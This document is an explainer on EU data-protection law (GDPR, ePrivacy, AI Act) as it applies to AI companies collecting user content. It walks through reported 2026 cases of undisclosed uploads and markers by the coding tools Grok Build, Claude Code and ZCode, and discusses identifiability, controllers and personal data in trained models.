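# EU data-protection law and the undisclosed collection of user content by AI companies

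## Which EU rules apply when an AI company collects what its users write or store?

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, is the EU's main law on the use of information about people. It has applied to companies of every kind since May 2018 and has no separate chapter on artificial intelligence. When someone types a question into a chatbot or lets a coding assistant open a folder of source code, the company behind the product receives data that often concerns identifiable people. When it does, the GDPR determines whether the company may collect the data and on what terms. Two other EU laws, the ePrivacy Directive and the AI Act, add narrower duties.

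AI companies receive much more than the text of a prompt. Christakis (2026) calls all of this "interaction data" in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, which compares the policies and settings of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The term covers prompts and answers, uploaded files, voice recordings, and device and account details such as the IP address and approximate location. It also covers the facts about a user that a "memory" feature stores and the flags that abuse-detection systems attach to a conversation.

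### From the user's device to the training data

Take a developer in Lyon who asks an AI coding assistant why an invoicing program rounds amounts wrongly.

A chatbot in a browser mostly receives what the user types or uploads, but a coding assistant runs on the developer's own machine and can open files by itself. In this case, the assistant begins by reading files, which might include the invoicing code, a test file with real customers' names and a configuration file containing a database password. The ePrivacy Directive applies to some reading of this kind even before anything leaves the computer.

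The assistant then sends a request to the model. Large models usually run on the company's servers, so the user's question and any code the model needs to answer it must be sent there. This step itself is hard to object to. In *What xAI's Grok Build CLI Actually Sends to xAI*, an otherwise critical analysis of one coding tool's network traffic, cereblab (2026) conceded that any cloud-based coding agent must send code to its server. cereblab also recorded the tool sending model requests, storage uploads and usage events for an outside analytics firm through separate channels, so a single user request can set off several transfers.

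Telemetry is data that software sends to its maker about the device, its settings and how people use the product, such as usage events and crash reports. It need not contain any user content. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Data policies*, which covers the coding tool Claude Code, described usage logging that excluded code and file paths, and error reports that users could turn off separately. The command for reporting a bug, however, sent Anthropic the full conversation history, including code. In its 2026 documentation, Anthropic also describes a feedback survey that uploads a session transcript only if the user selects "Yes", and says it will not train on those transcripts. Data that a company labels "diagnostics" or "feedback" can therefore range from a crash count to the developer's entire session.

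The company stores some of the content it receives. The developer may want to return to the conversation next week, and the company may want logs for security or billing. A choice that seems unrelated to storage can affect how long the company keeps the content. At one of the five providers that Christakis studied, a user who agrees to help improve the model also extends storage from 30 days to five years, although deleting a conversation overrides the longer period.

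Automated filters then scan conversations for abuse, and people read some of them. All five providers reserve the right to have people review conversations, but only Gemini's interface warns users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see. Depending on their policies, providers can keep a reviewed chat for up to three years after the user deletes it, and a safety score for up to seven years.

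Finally, the company may use the conversations to train a later model. When Christakis collected the documentation in February 2026, all five providers trained on consumer chats by default. Enterprise contracts usually exclude customers' data from training unless the customer opts in, so whether the developer's conversations are used may depend on whether an employer bought the subscription.

Under the GDPR, each of these steps is a processing operation that needs its own justification. A company can treat several operations together if they serve one purpose, such as sending a question to the model and returning the answer. Answering a question, measuring how people use the product and building a new model are three separate purposes. A user's request for help with a rounding error may justify transferring the relevant file, but it does not by itself justify keeping that file for five years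 or training on it.

### The GDPR's vocabulary and principles

The GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, called the data subject. The link to the person can be indirect, for instance through an online identifier or location data. Processing means doing anything with personal data, and the definition expressly includes collecting, storing, consulting, transmitting and erasing it. A company that receives and stores a file is therefore processing the personal data in it, even if no employee opens the file.

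The controller decides why and how to process the data, and it carries the main legal duties. A processor handles data only on a controller's instructions. One AI company can be both a controller for its consumer chatbot and a processor for a bank that licenses the same model for its staff.

Processing personal data requires at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6: the person's consent, the performance of a contract with that person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interest. Legitimate interest allows processing without consent if the processing is necessary for a lawful interest that the person's rights do not outweigh. Article 9 forbids processing special category data, which include data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies.

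Having a legal basis is not enough. The controller must also follow the principles in Article 5:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: the controller must have a legal basis, treat people fairly and be open with them about what it does with their data.
- Purpose limitation: it must collect data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not reuse them in a way that is incompatible with those purposes.
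- Data minimisation: it may process only data that are adequate, relevant and necessary for the purpose.
- Accuracy: it must keep data correct and, where necessary, up to date.
- Storage limitation: it may keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as the purpose requires, with some room for archiving, research and statistics.
- Integrity and confidentiality: it must protect data against unauthorised or unlawful processing and against accidental loss or damage.
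- Accountability: it must be able to demonstrate that it complies with the other principles.

The accountability principle requires an AI company to demonstrate that it complies. This matters because an outside researcher can record what leaves a laptop but can rarely see what happens on the company's servers.

The GDPR exempts individuals acting in a purely personal or household capacity. Someone who pastes a friend's message into a chatbot to ask for advice is normally exempt. The company that receives the message is still bound by the GDPR and owes duties to both the friend and the user.

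The ePrivacy Directive restricts storing or reading information on a user's device, whether or not the information is personal. The AI Act regulates AI systems and models themselves and requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC, points out in *Artificial Intelligence* that the Act draws on the GDPR's principles.

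Parts of this framework may change, because the European Commission has proposed a Digital Omnibus that would amend the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states' governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data while streamlining the rules for AI training. This is their opening position for talks with the European Parliament and the Commission. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that a split inside the Parliament's largest political group led to a pause in negotiations there. The existing rules apply until the institutions agree on a text and adopt it.

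### When the GDPR covers a company outside the EU

Many of the best-known AI companies are American or Chinese, but the GDPR can still apply to them if they have an office or subsidiary in the EU. Article 3(1) covers processing "in the context of the activities" of an EU establishment, wherever the processing takes place. The EU office need not handle any data itself. If a Berlin sales team markets a product to European customers and so makes it profitable, the parent company's processing of those customers' data can fall under the GDPR even if all of it happens outside the EU.

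Under Article 3(2), the GDPR applies to a company with no establishment in the EU in two situations. The first is when the company offers goods or services, including free ones, to people in the EU. The company must intend to reach people there, and having a website that is accessible in the EU does not prove that intention. Prices in euros, a German-language ordering page or references to European customers can prove it, especially in combination. A Californian AI start-up that sells subscriptions in euros and advertises to French developers would struggle to argue that it did not intend to reach people in the EU.

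The other situation is that the company monitors the behaviour of people in the EU. Whether collecting data online counts as monitoring depends on what the company does with the data, particularly whether it tracks individuals to profile them or predict their preferences. Telemetry that counts crashes across all installations would probably not count as monitoring. A record of one developer's working habits over several months, used to predict what that developer will buy, comes much closer.

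In both situations, the person's location matters rather than their citizenship. A Brazilian student in Lisbon has the same protection as a Portuguese one. An American tourist who opens a US-only app in Rome gains no protection from being there, because the app's maker never directed its service at people in the EU.

### Who enforces the rules

Each member state has at least one independent supervisory authority, such as Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) or Italy's Garante. These authorities handle complaints, open investigations, order companies to change their practices and impose fines. Each has power on its own territory. If that were the only rule, a company whose chatbot has users across the EU could face 27 parallel proceedings.

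For companies established in the EU, the GDPR assigns a lead authority to cross-border cases. This is the authority of the country where the company has its main establishment, which is normally the place of its central administration in the EU. If another EU office decides why and how to process data, and has the power to have those decisions carried out, that office counts as the main establishment instead.

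Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) is often the lead regulator because many technology companies chose Ireland for their European headquarters, as its *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) explains. Echo Live's *Tech giants working closely on AI compliance, says Data Protection Commission* names Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and OpenAI among the companies for which the DPC has this role. The DPC does some of its AI work before products launch, in voluntary consultations that it keeps separate from formal inquiries.

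A lead authority must send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can raise reasoned objections. If the authorities cannot settle their differences, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which they all sit, resolves the dispute with a binding decision. The EDPB also publishes guidelines and opinions on interpreting the GDPR. A national authority can sometimes act by itself. It can take up a case that substantially affects people only in its own country, but it must first inform the lead authority, which then has three weeks to decide whether to take the case over. In an emergency, it can also impose temporary measures on its own territory.

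A company outside the EU that falls under Article 3(2) has no main establishment there and therefore no lead authority. Each member state's authority may act against it within that state, and several may do so at once. The company must normally appoint a representative in the EU as a contact point, but the representative does not count as an establishment, so the company still has no lead authority. The prospect of facing several authorities gives an AI company with many European users a practical reason to open a real EU headquarters. Regulators, however, find it hard to collect a fine from a company that has no staff or assets within their reach.

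A company can challenge a data-protection authority's decision against it in the national courts. A user can sue the company directly and claim compensation for damage, whether or not an authority has investigated. When a national court is unsure what the GDPR means, it can refer the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose interpretation binds courts and authorities in every member state.

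### Three forms of hidden collection

Hidden collection means collection that a company did not specifically tell its users about, or that continues after a setting appears to have switched it off. The GDPR does not use the term. Hidden collection takes three forms, which raise different legal questions.

In some cases, no privacy policy, help page or screen in the product mentions that the software sends a given kind of data. This plainly conflicts with the transparency principle, but outsiders have trouble proving that the company disclosed nothing, because a disclosure may be in a document they did not check. For instance, cereblab reported finding no description of Grok Build's storage upload in the installation script and quickstart materials, but expressly did not extend the claim to all of xAI's documentation.

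More often the company has disclosed something, but only in general terms. A policy might state that the provider collects "content and usage information to improve our services", while the software copies a whole project folder to the provider's servers. The company can argue that this wording covers the copying, and a user can answer that nobody who read it would have expected that. The outcome depends on how specific a notice has to be, and on whether "improving services" is an explicit purpose under Article 5.

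A company may also disclose the collection but offer a control that does less than it appears to. The usual example is a training opt-out, which may not stop collection or storage. When cereblab switched off Grok Build's "Improve the model" setting, the tool still uploaded the whole project. xAI disabled the upload in July 2026. xAI could argue that the setting worked as described, because its label, read literally, covered only training. A critic could reply that many people who switch off such a setting believe they have stopped the company from taking their files, and the fairness principle gives weight to users' reasonable expectations. A control can also lose its effect without the user noticing. On at least two of the chatbot services that Christakis examined, clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down once overrides the user's training opt-out for the entire conversation.

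## What have AI coding tools been found sending without telling users?

Independent developers examined three AI coding tools in 2026 and found that each did something its maker had not clearly told users about. Grok Build, from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, uploaded entire software projects. ZCode, from the Chinese company Z.ai, packaged entire projects and tried to upload them, and sometimes succeeded. Anthropic's Claude Code hid a few facts about some users' setups in the punctuation of its requests, but sent no extra files.

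Grok Build and ZCode both collected repositories. A repository is a project's folder together with a record of every change to its files, which most developers keep with a program called Git. If someone saves a password in a project by mistake and deletes it the next day, the password stays in that record. The record also holds abandoned drafts and usually the name and email address of whoever made each change.

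### Grok Build: whole projects in xAI's cloud storage

The main evidence about Grok Build comes from traffic that cereblab intercepted while running version 0.2.93 of the tool on a Mac. cereblab sent the traffic through a proxy, a program that relays data between an application and the internet. The proxy decrypted each request and recorded its destination, its size and whether the server accepted it. cereblab also planted unique strings, including fake passwords, in the test files, so any such string in the traffic could have come from only one file.

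The recordings contained two separate flows of data. One carried the conversation with the model, including the contents of any file the tool opened for the task. When Grok Build opened the kind of file where developers keep passwords and access keys, it sent the fake passwords to xAI unmasked. It also put a copy into an archive of the session, which xAI's storage server accepted.

The other flow carried the whole repository. cereblab told Grok Build to reply "OK" and not to open any files, but it still uploaded the project as a Git bundle, a single file from which Git can rebuild a repository and its history. When cereblab rebuilt the repository, it contained 47 files, the full history and an exact copy of a file planted for the test. A second, unrelated project gave the same result.

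In an earlier run, cereblab had used a 12 GB repository of random data, none of which the tool read. By the time cereblab stopped recording, the tool had uploaded 5.10 GiB to storage but exchanged only 192 KB with the model. The upload was about 27,800 times larger, so the model cannot have needed the files to do its work. Uploads also continued after cereblab had used up the free quota for the model, so the copying did not depend on the model answering.

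Other users reported similar behaviour, with weaker evidence. In a comment under cereblab's analysis, a developer called wetlink reported finding 339 queued uploads across four repositories in the tool's local logs, though queued uploads are not always completed. In one session, the tool had treated a user's entire home folder as the project. Willison (2026), in *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*, quotes another user who ran the tool in a home folder and reported seeing it upload SSH keys, a password manager's database, documents and photos.

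Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads. The setting was on during the 12 GB run and off when cereblab captured the Git bundle, and xAI's server sent the tool an instruction that enabled uploads even when it was off. A line in a configuration file did block the project upload, even when wetlink deliberately tried to force uploads on, but users had to know that the line existed. xAI later pointed users to a command called /privacy, which cereblab found controlled whether xAI retained data but did not limit what the tool sent.

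The uploads stopped on 13 July. The Hacker News, a security news site, reports that cereblab retested the same version six times and recorded no uploads to storage. xAI had changed a setting on its server without issuing an update. A separate analysis of the later version 0.2.99 found the upload code still in the program, so xAI could have switched the uploads back on in the same way.

xAI responded in posts on X. It said that it never stored code from enterprise teams with "zero data retention", and that consumers could run /privacy to stop retention and delete data they had already synced. Musk wrote that keeping some data helped with debugging and that the company always respected privacy settings, according to Gergely, in *Grok’s CLI caught uploading all your local files to the cloud*. Musk also promised that all data uploaded until then would be "completely and utterly deleted". On 14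 July, cereblab had no confirmation that the deletion was complete.

The next day, xAI published Grok Build's source code. Willison found remnants of the upload code in it, including a function that now only returns an error. xAI released the code without its earlier change history, so outsiders cannot trace how the upload feature developed. In its announcement, xAI said it had switched off default retention for all users from 12 July and was deleting the coding data it had kept. It added, "When data upload was disabled, this choice was respected."

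In the passage Willison quotes, xAI does not name a particular control, so whether that sentence is accurate depends on which one xAI meant. It may well be true of the configuration file, and wetlink's test supports this. If xAI also counts "Improve the model" as a way to disable uploads, cereblab's recordings contradict the sentence.

cereblab published a list of things that the tests had not proved, above all that xAI trained models on the uploaded code. The recordings establish that the data left the computer and that xAI's server accepted and stored them. They cannot establish what xAI did next. cereblab also did not test whether the tool uploads files that a developer has told Git to ignore, or whether a filter would catch passwords in more realistic formats. Some other account type or setting might have prevented the upload. The 12 GB recording ended before the upload finished, and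 cereblab had kept no logs of similar runs with smaller projects.

In an early draft of the analysis, cereblab concluded that the large uploads had failed. It withdrew that claim because its first measuring tool had missed data going directly to Google's servers, where xAI rented storage. According to The Hacker News, xAI had also not said why it uploaded whole repositories by default, how long it kept them or how many users were affected.

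### How rival tools compared

cereblab also ran rival coding tools through a comparison. As The Hacker News reports, neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex sent a repository bundle. Google's Gemini tool sent none while idle, but it reached its usage quota before finishing a realistic task, so the result for Gemini is incomplete.

Gergely argues that a company doesn't need the full code to make a large project searchable. He points to Cursor, a coding tool that now has the same owner as Grok Build. Cursor indexes the project on the user's computer and sends embeddings, which are numerical representations of the code, to a server that does not store the project itself. Gergely also rejects Musk's explanation about debugging, because a project's change history and passwords are of no use for that purpose. These are an engineer's judgements about what the tool needed, not evidence of why xAI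 built the feature.

The comparison checked for copies of whole projects. It was not designed to detect a tool changing a few characters in an otherwise normal request, as Claude Code did until the beginning of July.

### Claude Code: a marker in the punctuation

In *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, published on 30 June, a developer writing as Thereallo (2026) described a function found by reading the code of version 2.1.196. Claude Code sends the model background instructions along with the user's request, including a sentence giving the date. The function could change the punctuation of that sentence to carry a message. Steganography is the technique of hiding information in something that looks ordinary.

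The function did nothing for most users, because it ran only if someone had set Claude Code to send its requests to an address other than Anthropic's server. Companies do this to route traffic through an internal gateway, for example, and some researchers and resellers of Claude access also do it.

When it found such an address, Claude Code checked the computer's time zone. If this was Asia/Shanghai or Asia/Urumqi, it wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens. It also compared the server's address with a list of domains and a list of keywords such as "deepseek" and "zhipu", which refer to Chinese AI companies. The result determined the apostrophe in "Today's":

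| Server address | Apostrophe in the date sentence |
|---|---|
| No match | Ordinary straight apostrophe |
| Matches the domain list | Right single quotation mark (U+2019) |
| Contains an AI company keyword | Modifier letter apostrophe (U+02BC) |
| Matches both lists | Modifier letter prime (U+02B9) |

Four apostrophes and two date formats gave eight combinations. The domain list had 147 entries, according to *Anthropic 回应 Claude Code 暗藏代码检测中国用户*, a report by 杨 (2026) on the Chinese news site DoNews. The entries included Baidu, Alibaba and many services that relay requests to Claude. One entry that Thereallo decoded was "cn", so any address ending in .cn matched. Anthropic had scrambled both lists inside the program, so searching it for readable text would not reveal them.

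The marker was metadata about the user's setup and contained no user content (prompts, files or source code). But in the code that Thereallo published, the same block of instructions included the user's email address if Claude Code had one, which matters for whether the marker is personal data.

Thereallo read the code but did not record a marked request in transit, because the machine used Anthropic's standard address and the check did not run with that address. The technical description is still well supported, because other users found the same code and Anthropic did not dispute the details, as 屠 (2026) reports in *偷藏3个月，Anthropic删除识别“中国AI”的隐藏代码*. It is less clear what Anthropic did with the marker. Thereallo assumed that Anthropic's servers read it but could not observe this. A request with a custom address also goes first to the server at that address, so the marker would have reached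 Anthropic only if that server's operator forwarded the instructions unchanged.

Thariq Shihipar, an Anthropic engineer who works on Claude Code, confirmed the practice on X. Shihipar called it an experiment that the team had launched in March to combat unauthorised resale of accounts and distillation, the training of another model on Claude's answers. Shihipar said the team had since introduced stronger protections and had already intended to remove the check. The check was in the released product from 2 April until Anthropic removed it at the beginning of July. 杨 notes that the release notes had never mentioned it, and Shihipar did not explain the omission.

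Users disagreed about how serious this was. Some thought that checking a time zone and a proxy address differed little from the telemetry that many programs collect. Thereallo accepted that Anthropic had a reason to look for resellers and did not consider the feature malicious, but argued that the company should have used a documented telemetry field. Anthropic may have hidden the signal because a reseller could easily have deleted an openly labelled field before passing a request on. But anyone who found the hidden signal could also defeat it easily, by changing the computer's time zone or the server's name, though Thereallo mentions no setting for switching it off. Resellers had a strong incentive to do this, while developers behind a company gateway had no reason to suspect that the signal existed.

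### ZCode: encrypted copies that only Z.ai could open

The evidence about ZCode comes mainly from a developer known as ferstar, who published an analysis on 18 September 2026. ferstar had noticed that ZCode's folder had grown to more than 700 MB. According to DoNews' *智谱ZCode上传全量代码库，是否合规？* (2026), the folder contained a 313 MB encrypted archive that ZCode had made from one of ferstar's commercial projects. A status file recorded 564 failed attempts to upload the archive. ferstar then unpacked the program, read its code and checked which servers it was connected to.

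A list that accompanied the archive named 42,411 files. Source code and documents made up about 13.4% of the volume, and the rest was Git data, mostly cached copies of large files and the history of changes. According to Huxiu's *智谱ZCode传包风波，那些没回答的事* (2026), ZCode approved the Git folder before applying its filters to exclude password files and anything larger than 1 MB, so passwords that a developer had deleted from the project long ago could remain in the archive. Each snapshot also included ZCode's general settings, which were not part of the project.

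Before uploading a snapshot, ZCode requested permission and a public key, which can encrypt data but not decrypt it, from Z.ai's server. It then compressed and encrypted the project on the user's computer and addressed the archive to storage that Z.ai used at Alibaba Cloud. Z.ai kept the matching private key, so neither ferstar nor the ZCode program could open the archive. The encryption protected the data from third parties in transit, but Z.ai could still read it. ferstar argued that a backup intended for the user would have left the key with the user.

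ZCode took a snapshot before each prompt and another when a task ended, as long as the user was logged in. ferstar counted as many as 62 in one session. Two switches appeared relevant, but "Optimise experience" controlled only whether Z.ai could train on the data, and "Repository snapshot index" controlled only whether Z.ai's server indexed a snapshot after receiving it. With both off, ZCode still packed the project and tried to upload it. When ferstar deleted the waiting archive, the program made a new one within half an hour.

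ZCode's privacy policy covered text, files and code that users submitted in conversation. DoNews found that it did not mention background copies of whole projects. Huxiu adds that, under the policy, users would be notified separately and asked for consent if a new feature collected information not reasonably related to the original purpose.

### Which ZCode uploads reached the server

The 313 MB archive never left ferstar's computer. Antipov's *ИИ для программистов тайно отправлял их проекты в облако* (2026) attributes the failed uploads to a size limit. Some coverage, including Goodtech's *ZCode pris la main dans le sac* (2026), still said the archive had been siphoned off to the cloud.

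Smaller uploads succeeded. Stan (2026) reports in *Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* that Z.ai's server accepted a snapshot of a public repository with 538 files, about 15 KB after compression. Another developer, Feng Ruohang, repeated ferstar's checks on a Mac. In the records of four workspaces, Feng found at least one snapshot with a mark that ZCode writes only after the server confirms receipt, according to Huxiu. Stan (2026) reports in *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded* that Feng counted at least three uploaded files. Feng also found that with every prompt, ZCode requested permission from Z.ai's server to upload and sent a snapshot only if the server granted it, so Z.ai could control which snapshots it received.

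Chengming Technology, a company in the Chinese city of Taiyuan, has made a much more serious allegation. In a letter summarised by 杨 (2026), in *遭智谱ZCode上传公司数据，承明科技发函追责*, Chengming told Z.ai that its own investigation had found uploads of complete project archives containing source code, database passwords, cloud credentials and employees' personal information. Chengming also reported detecting an upload in the early hours of 18 September, the day Z.ai announced that it had fixed the problem. It demanded that Z.ai delete all of Chengming's data, provide a full record of who had accessed the data and explain how it stored the private key, all by 10 October. Chengming also asked which company was responsible, because ZCode's traffic went to a company in Singapore although users had contracts with one in Beijing.

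Caixin's *智谱被指未经用户允许上传数据 随后致歉并开源ZCode* (2026) reports that Z.ai rejects these allegations as untrue. If Chengming is right, confidential business and staff data reached Z.ai's storage. The upload that ferstar documented does not establish this, because the repository was already public.

### Z.ai's explanation and the outside checks

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, apologised in a statement within hours of ferstar's publication. iFeng's *智谱ZCode就代码库数据上传致歉* (2026) reports that the company traced the problem to a code-indexing feature that also let users return to earlier versions of their work. Repo Wiki, part of that feature, generated project documentation in the cloud, which could trigger an upload of the repository. Z.ai said that it destroyed the uploaded data as soon as it had generated the documentation. It had switched the indexing feature on by default at launch, and said this was why users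 were affected.

The explanation does not account for some of ferstar's findings. ZCode took snapshots before every prompt, whether or not anyone wanted documentation. According to its current manual, Repo Wiki does not read a project's Git history, so the feature evidently does not need the data that filled most of the archive. Huxiu also reports that a change log dated 16 September, two days before ferstar's analysis, listed a reduction in the memory used for "repository snapshot uploads". Z.ai later deleted the entry. Engineers do not usually optimise what they consider a malfunction, so the entry suggests that at least some people at Z.ai knew about the uploads and treated them as a normal feature.

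Huxiu considers whether Z.ai wanted the snapshots as training data. A project's history records how developers changed their code and why, and snapshots around each prompt can reveal whether a user kept or undid the model's work. Both would be useful for training a coding model. But Z.ai could have collected the prompts and code changes without also copying hundreds of megabytes of cached files. Huxiu therefore thinks an aggressive product decision and careless engineering explain the evidence better than a deliberate plan to collect training data.

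Z.ai published a second statement on 21 September, reproduced in full in *智谱 ZCode 官宣开源* (杨, 2026). The company said it had kept none of the code data and had never used it for training. Version 3.14.0 of ZCode no longer contained Repo Wiki or the code that made and uploaded snapshots. Z.ai had also commissioned two outside checks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, found no data in the storage area that ZCode had used. The security firm NSFOCUS confirmed that Z.ai had deleted the storage area and its contents, and found no function in the new version that could send out a project.

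Z.ai released the program's source code on the same day. Stan reports that ferstar confirmed the upload code was gone, but the published repository contained only two commits. So, as with Grok Build, outsiders can inspect the corrected version but cannot see who added the uploads or when. Li (2026) adds in *Z.ai's ZCode crisis exposes AI coding's enterprise trust gap* that Z.ai was preparing a zero-data-retention option for the platform where it sells access to its models.

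The two organisations carried out their checks after Z.ai had finished its corrections. An empty storage area is good evidence that the data are no longer there, but it does not show how long Z.ai kept earlier snapshots, whether anyone decrypted them or whether Z.ai had copied them elsewhere. On 24 September, TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) reported that Z.ai had still not released the full audit reports or disclosed whether anyone had accessed or decrypted the data. The public therefore had only Z.ai's word that it never trained on users' code.

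## When is user content personal data, and who answers for it?

The GDPR covers an uploaded repository only to the extent that it contains personal data, such as customer records. A repository of nothing but sorting algorithms may contain none. Two companies holding the same file can have different duties, because whether data counts as personal depends partly on whether the company holding it can identify the people it relates to.

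### How the Court of Justice tests identifiability

To be personal data, information must relate to an identifiable person. It relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. To decide whether the person is identifiable, courts and regulators consider all the means that the company or someone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) applied this test to internet addresses in *Breyer*. Patrick Breyer had sued Germany because federal websites stored their visitors' dynamic IP addresses, which internet providers change from time to time. Inside Privacy's *CJEU confirms dynamic IP addresses to be personal data* explains that the websites could identify a visitor only by combining their records with the internet provider's. According to the CJEU's *Judgment in Case C-582/14* (2016), such an address is still personal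 data for a website operator that has legal means of obtaining the missing information. The court disregards means that the law prohibits or that would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and labour.

The CJEU's *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025) concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. The SRB sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, labelled with random codes that only the SRB could match to names. Its privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte, and some of the people affected complained.

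The court held that a personal opinion by its nature relates to its author, because it expresses that person's thinking. The comments remained personal data for the SRB, which could still identify the authors. For Deloitte they might not be personal data, but only if Deloitte could neither undo the coding nor identify the authors in another way, such as by cross-checking other information. The court did not decide whether Deloitte met those conditions. The complaint was about the SRB's duty to inform people when it collected their comments, and for that duty only the SRB's own ability to identify them mattered. The case arose under the separate regulation for EU institutions, but the court interprets the definition of personal data the same way under the GDPR.

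A company cannot use this ruling to escape its duties by passing on coded data. If the recipient can reasonably identify the person, the data are personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the company that supplied them. An AI company that runs a chatbot usually has the user's account details, so it is in the SRB's position. A contractor that rates conversations without seeing names might be in Deloitte's position.

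The European Commission's proposal to narrow the definition of personal data is still formally pending, but the member states' governments rejected it in October 2026, as White reports, and the Parliament had not yet adopted a position.

### Prompts, code, test files and the time-zone marker

A prompt that someone types while logged in is personal data for the provider, because the account links it to an email address or a payment card. Even a request to fix a rounding error records what a particular person was working on at a particular time. A prompt typed without an account may still be personal data, because the provider receives an IP address, and under *Breyer* that can be enough if the provider has legal means of tracing the subscriber. The text can also identify its author, for instance when someone pastes in a CV, so removing the account number does not always make a conversation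 anonymous for a contractor who reads it.

A repository uploaded with its Git history almost always contains personal data, because the history usually names whoever made each change. If an employer used the history to judge a developer's output, that purpose would link the code itself to the developer. Without the history, the same code may reveal nothing about anyone.

A comment in the code such as "ugly workaround, Marta insisted" can relate to both Marta and whoever wrote it. The CJEU has treated an examiner's remarks on an exam paper as the personal data of both the candidate and the examiner, and it relied on that ruling in the later case. A nickname can still identify someone if it leads to a public profile with their real name. The GDPR also covers names that have been published, so any author names in the public repository that Z.ai's server accepted are still personal data.

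A test file is personal data for anyone who holds it if it contains real customers' names and addresses, but not if the customers are invented. Some developers replace the names with customer numbers. An AI provider that receives only the numbers may be unable to identify anyone. If so, the file is anonymous for the provider but still personal data for the developer's employer. A tool that uploads the whole project can undo this protection, because the table that matches numbers with names may be in another folder. A database password in the project would not undo it if the law prohibited the provider from using the password to look up the names.

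Claude Code's hidden marker is harder to classify. On its own, it cannot single anyone out, because it has only eight combinations of punctuation and more than a billion people live in the time zone it checked for. But the marker was part of a request that could also contain the user's email address. If Anthropic received the request and could connect it with an individual's account, the marker was information about that person, for example that their computer used Chinese time. The marker's purpose also supports treating it as personal data, since Anthropic wanted to detect resellers and people copying its model. Anthropic could reply that a reseller's account may belong to a company, and that it cannot identify the many individuals who use the account. This may be right for some requests, but not where the email address or the prompt identifies the user.

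### What falls outside the GDPR

A compression algorithm, a chemical formula or the design of an unreleased product is not personal data if nothing connects it with an individual. The GDPR protects living people, so a company cannot invoke it to protect its own trade secrets. An access key for a company's server is usually not personal data either, unless it belongs to a named employee and so relates to that person. Trade-secret law, copyright, a contract or the ePrivacy Directive may still protect such material.

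Uploads of whole projects usually mix personal and other data. The GDPR applies to the personal data in the upload, whether or not the provider knew they were there. Uploads that include special category data are especially risky. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) cites a 2023 CJEU ruling on companies that collect sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection. Under that ruling, Article 9 prohibits processing the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies. An AI company that copies a clinic's repository could fall under this prohibition because of one file of diagnoses.

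Encrypted personal data is still covered by the GDPR for a company that holds the key. Z.ai kept the private key to ZCode's archives, much as the SRB had kept the list of names. The 2025 ruling concerned codes rather than encryption, but the same reasoning applies. Alibaba Cloud, whose storage Z.ai used, might argue that it held only unreadable data, but that would not change Z.ai's position. A backup service has a better argument that the data it holds is outside the GDPR if only the user has the key.

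### When a trained model contains personal data

A company that deletes the user content it used to train a model may still hold personal data in the model itself. A model consists of numerical parameters and does not normally contain records that anyone could look up, but training data can remain "absorbed" in the parameters, and researchers have extracted personal data from some models. In a 2024 opinion requested by Ireland's DPC, the EDPB therefore rejected the view that a trained model is always anonymous and said that authorities should assess each one individually.

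Some models cannot be anonymous because their purpose is to provide personal data about people in the training set. The EDPB's example is a model tuned on recordings of someone's voice in order to imitate it. Any other model counts as anonymous only if both of the following are insignificant for every person in the training data:

- the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model;
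- the likelihood that someone could obtain the data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident.

The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Relevant factors include how unusual the training records are, who has access to the model, what other information could help an attacker and how much an attack would cost. An authority may expect a public model to be more resistant to attack than a model that only a company's own staff can use.

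A developer can support its claim by showing that it filtered out personal data before training. It can also use differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much influence on the model. Further evidence can come from test attacks such as membership inference, in which the tester tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. But passing a test shows only that the model resists that kind of attack. If the developer's documentation does not satisfy the authority that the measures worked, the authority can find a breach of the accountability principle.

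For coding tools, the test is whether a developer's email address or a customer's record could reappear in code that the model writes for a stranger. If that is reasonably likely, the model itself contains personal data, and deleting the uploaded repositories does not remove that data from the model.

The EDPB's opinion does not bind the courts, and it predates the CJEU's ruling in the SRB case. The EDPB had argued in that case that data should remain personal even when they reach a recipient who cannot identify anyone, and the CJEU disagreed. A business that only sends queries to another company's model might now argue that the model is anonymous from its own point of view. A developer that publishes its model has a weaker argument, because recipients may be able to extract personal data from it.

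### Who is the controller?

The provider of a consumer chatbot is normally the controller. It designs the service, sets the storage periods and decides whether to train on conversations, while the user can accept the terms and change a few settings.

When a company buys the service for its staff, it is normally the controller, because it decides that its developers will use an assistant to work on its code. The provider is then a processor. Article 28 requires a contract that sets out the subject, duration and purpose of the processing and the types of data. The provider may act only on the customer's documented instructions. It must protect the data, obtain authorisation before using subcontractors, and delete or return all the data when the service ends. The customer may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of complying with the GDPR.

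Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that breaks the regulation by deciding for itself why and how to process data becomes the controller for that processing, even if the contract calls it a "processor". If a provider has promised to use users' code only to answer questions and then uses it to improve its own model, it needs a legal basis for that use and must meet a controller's other duties.

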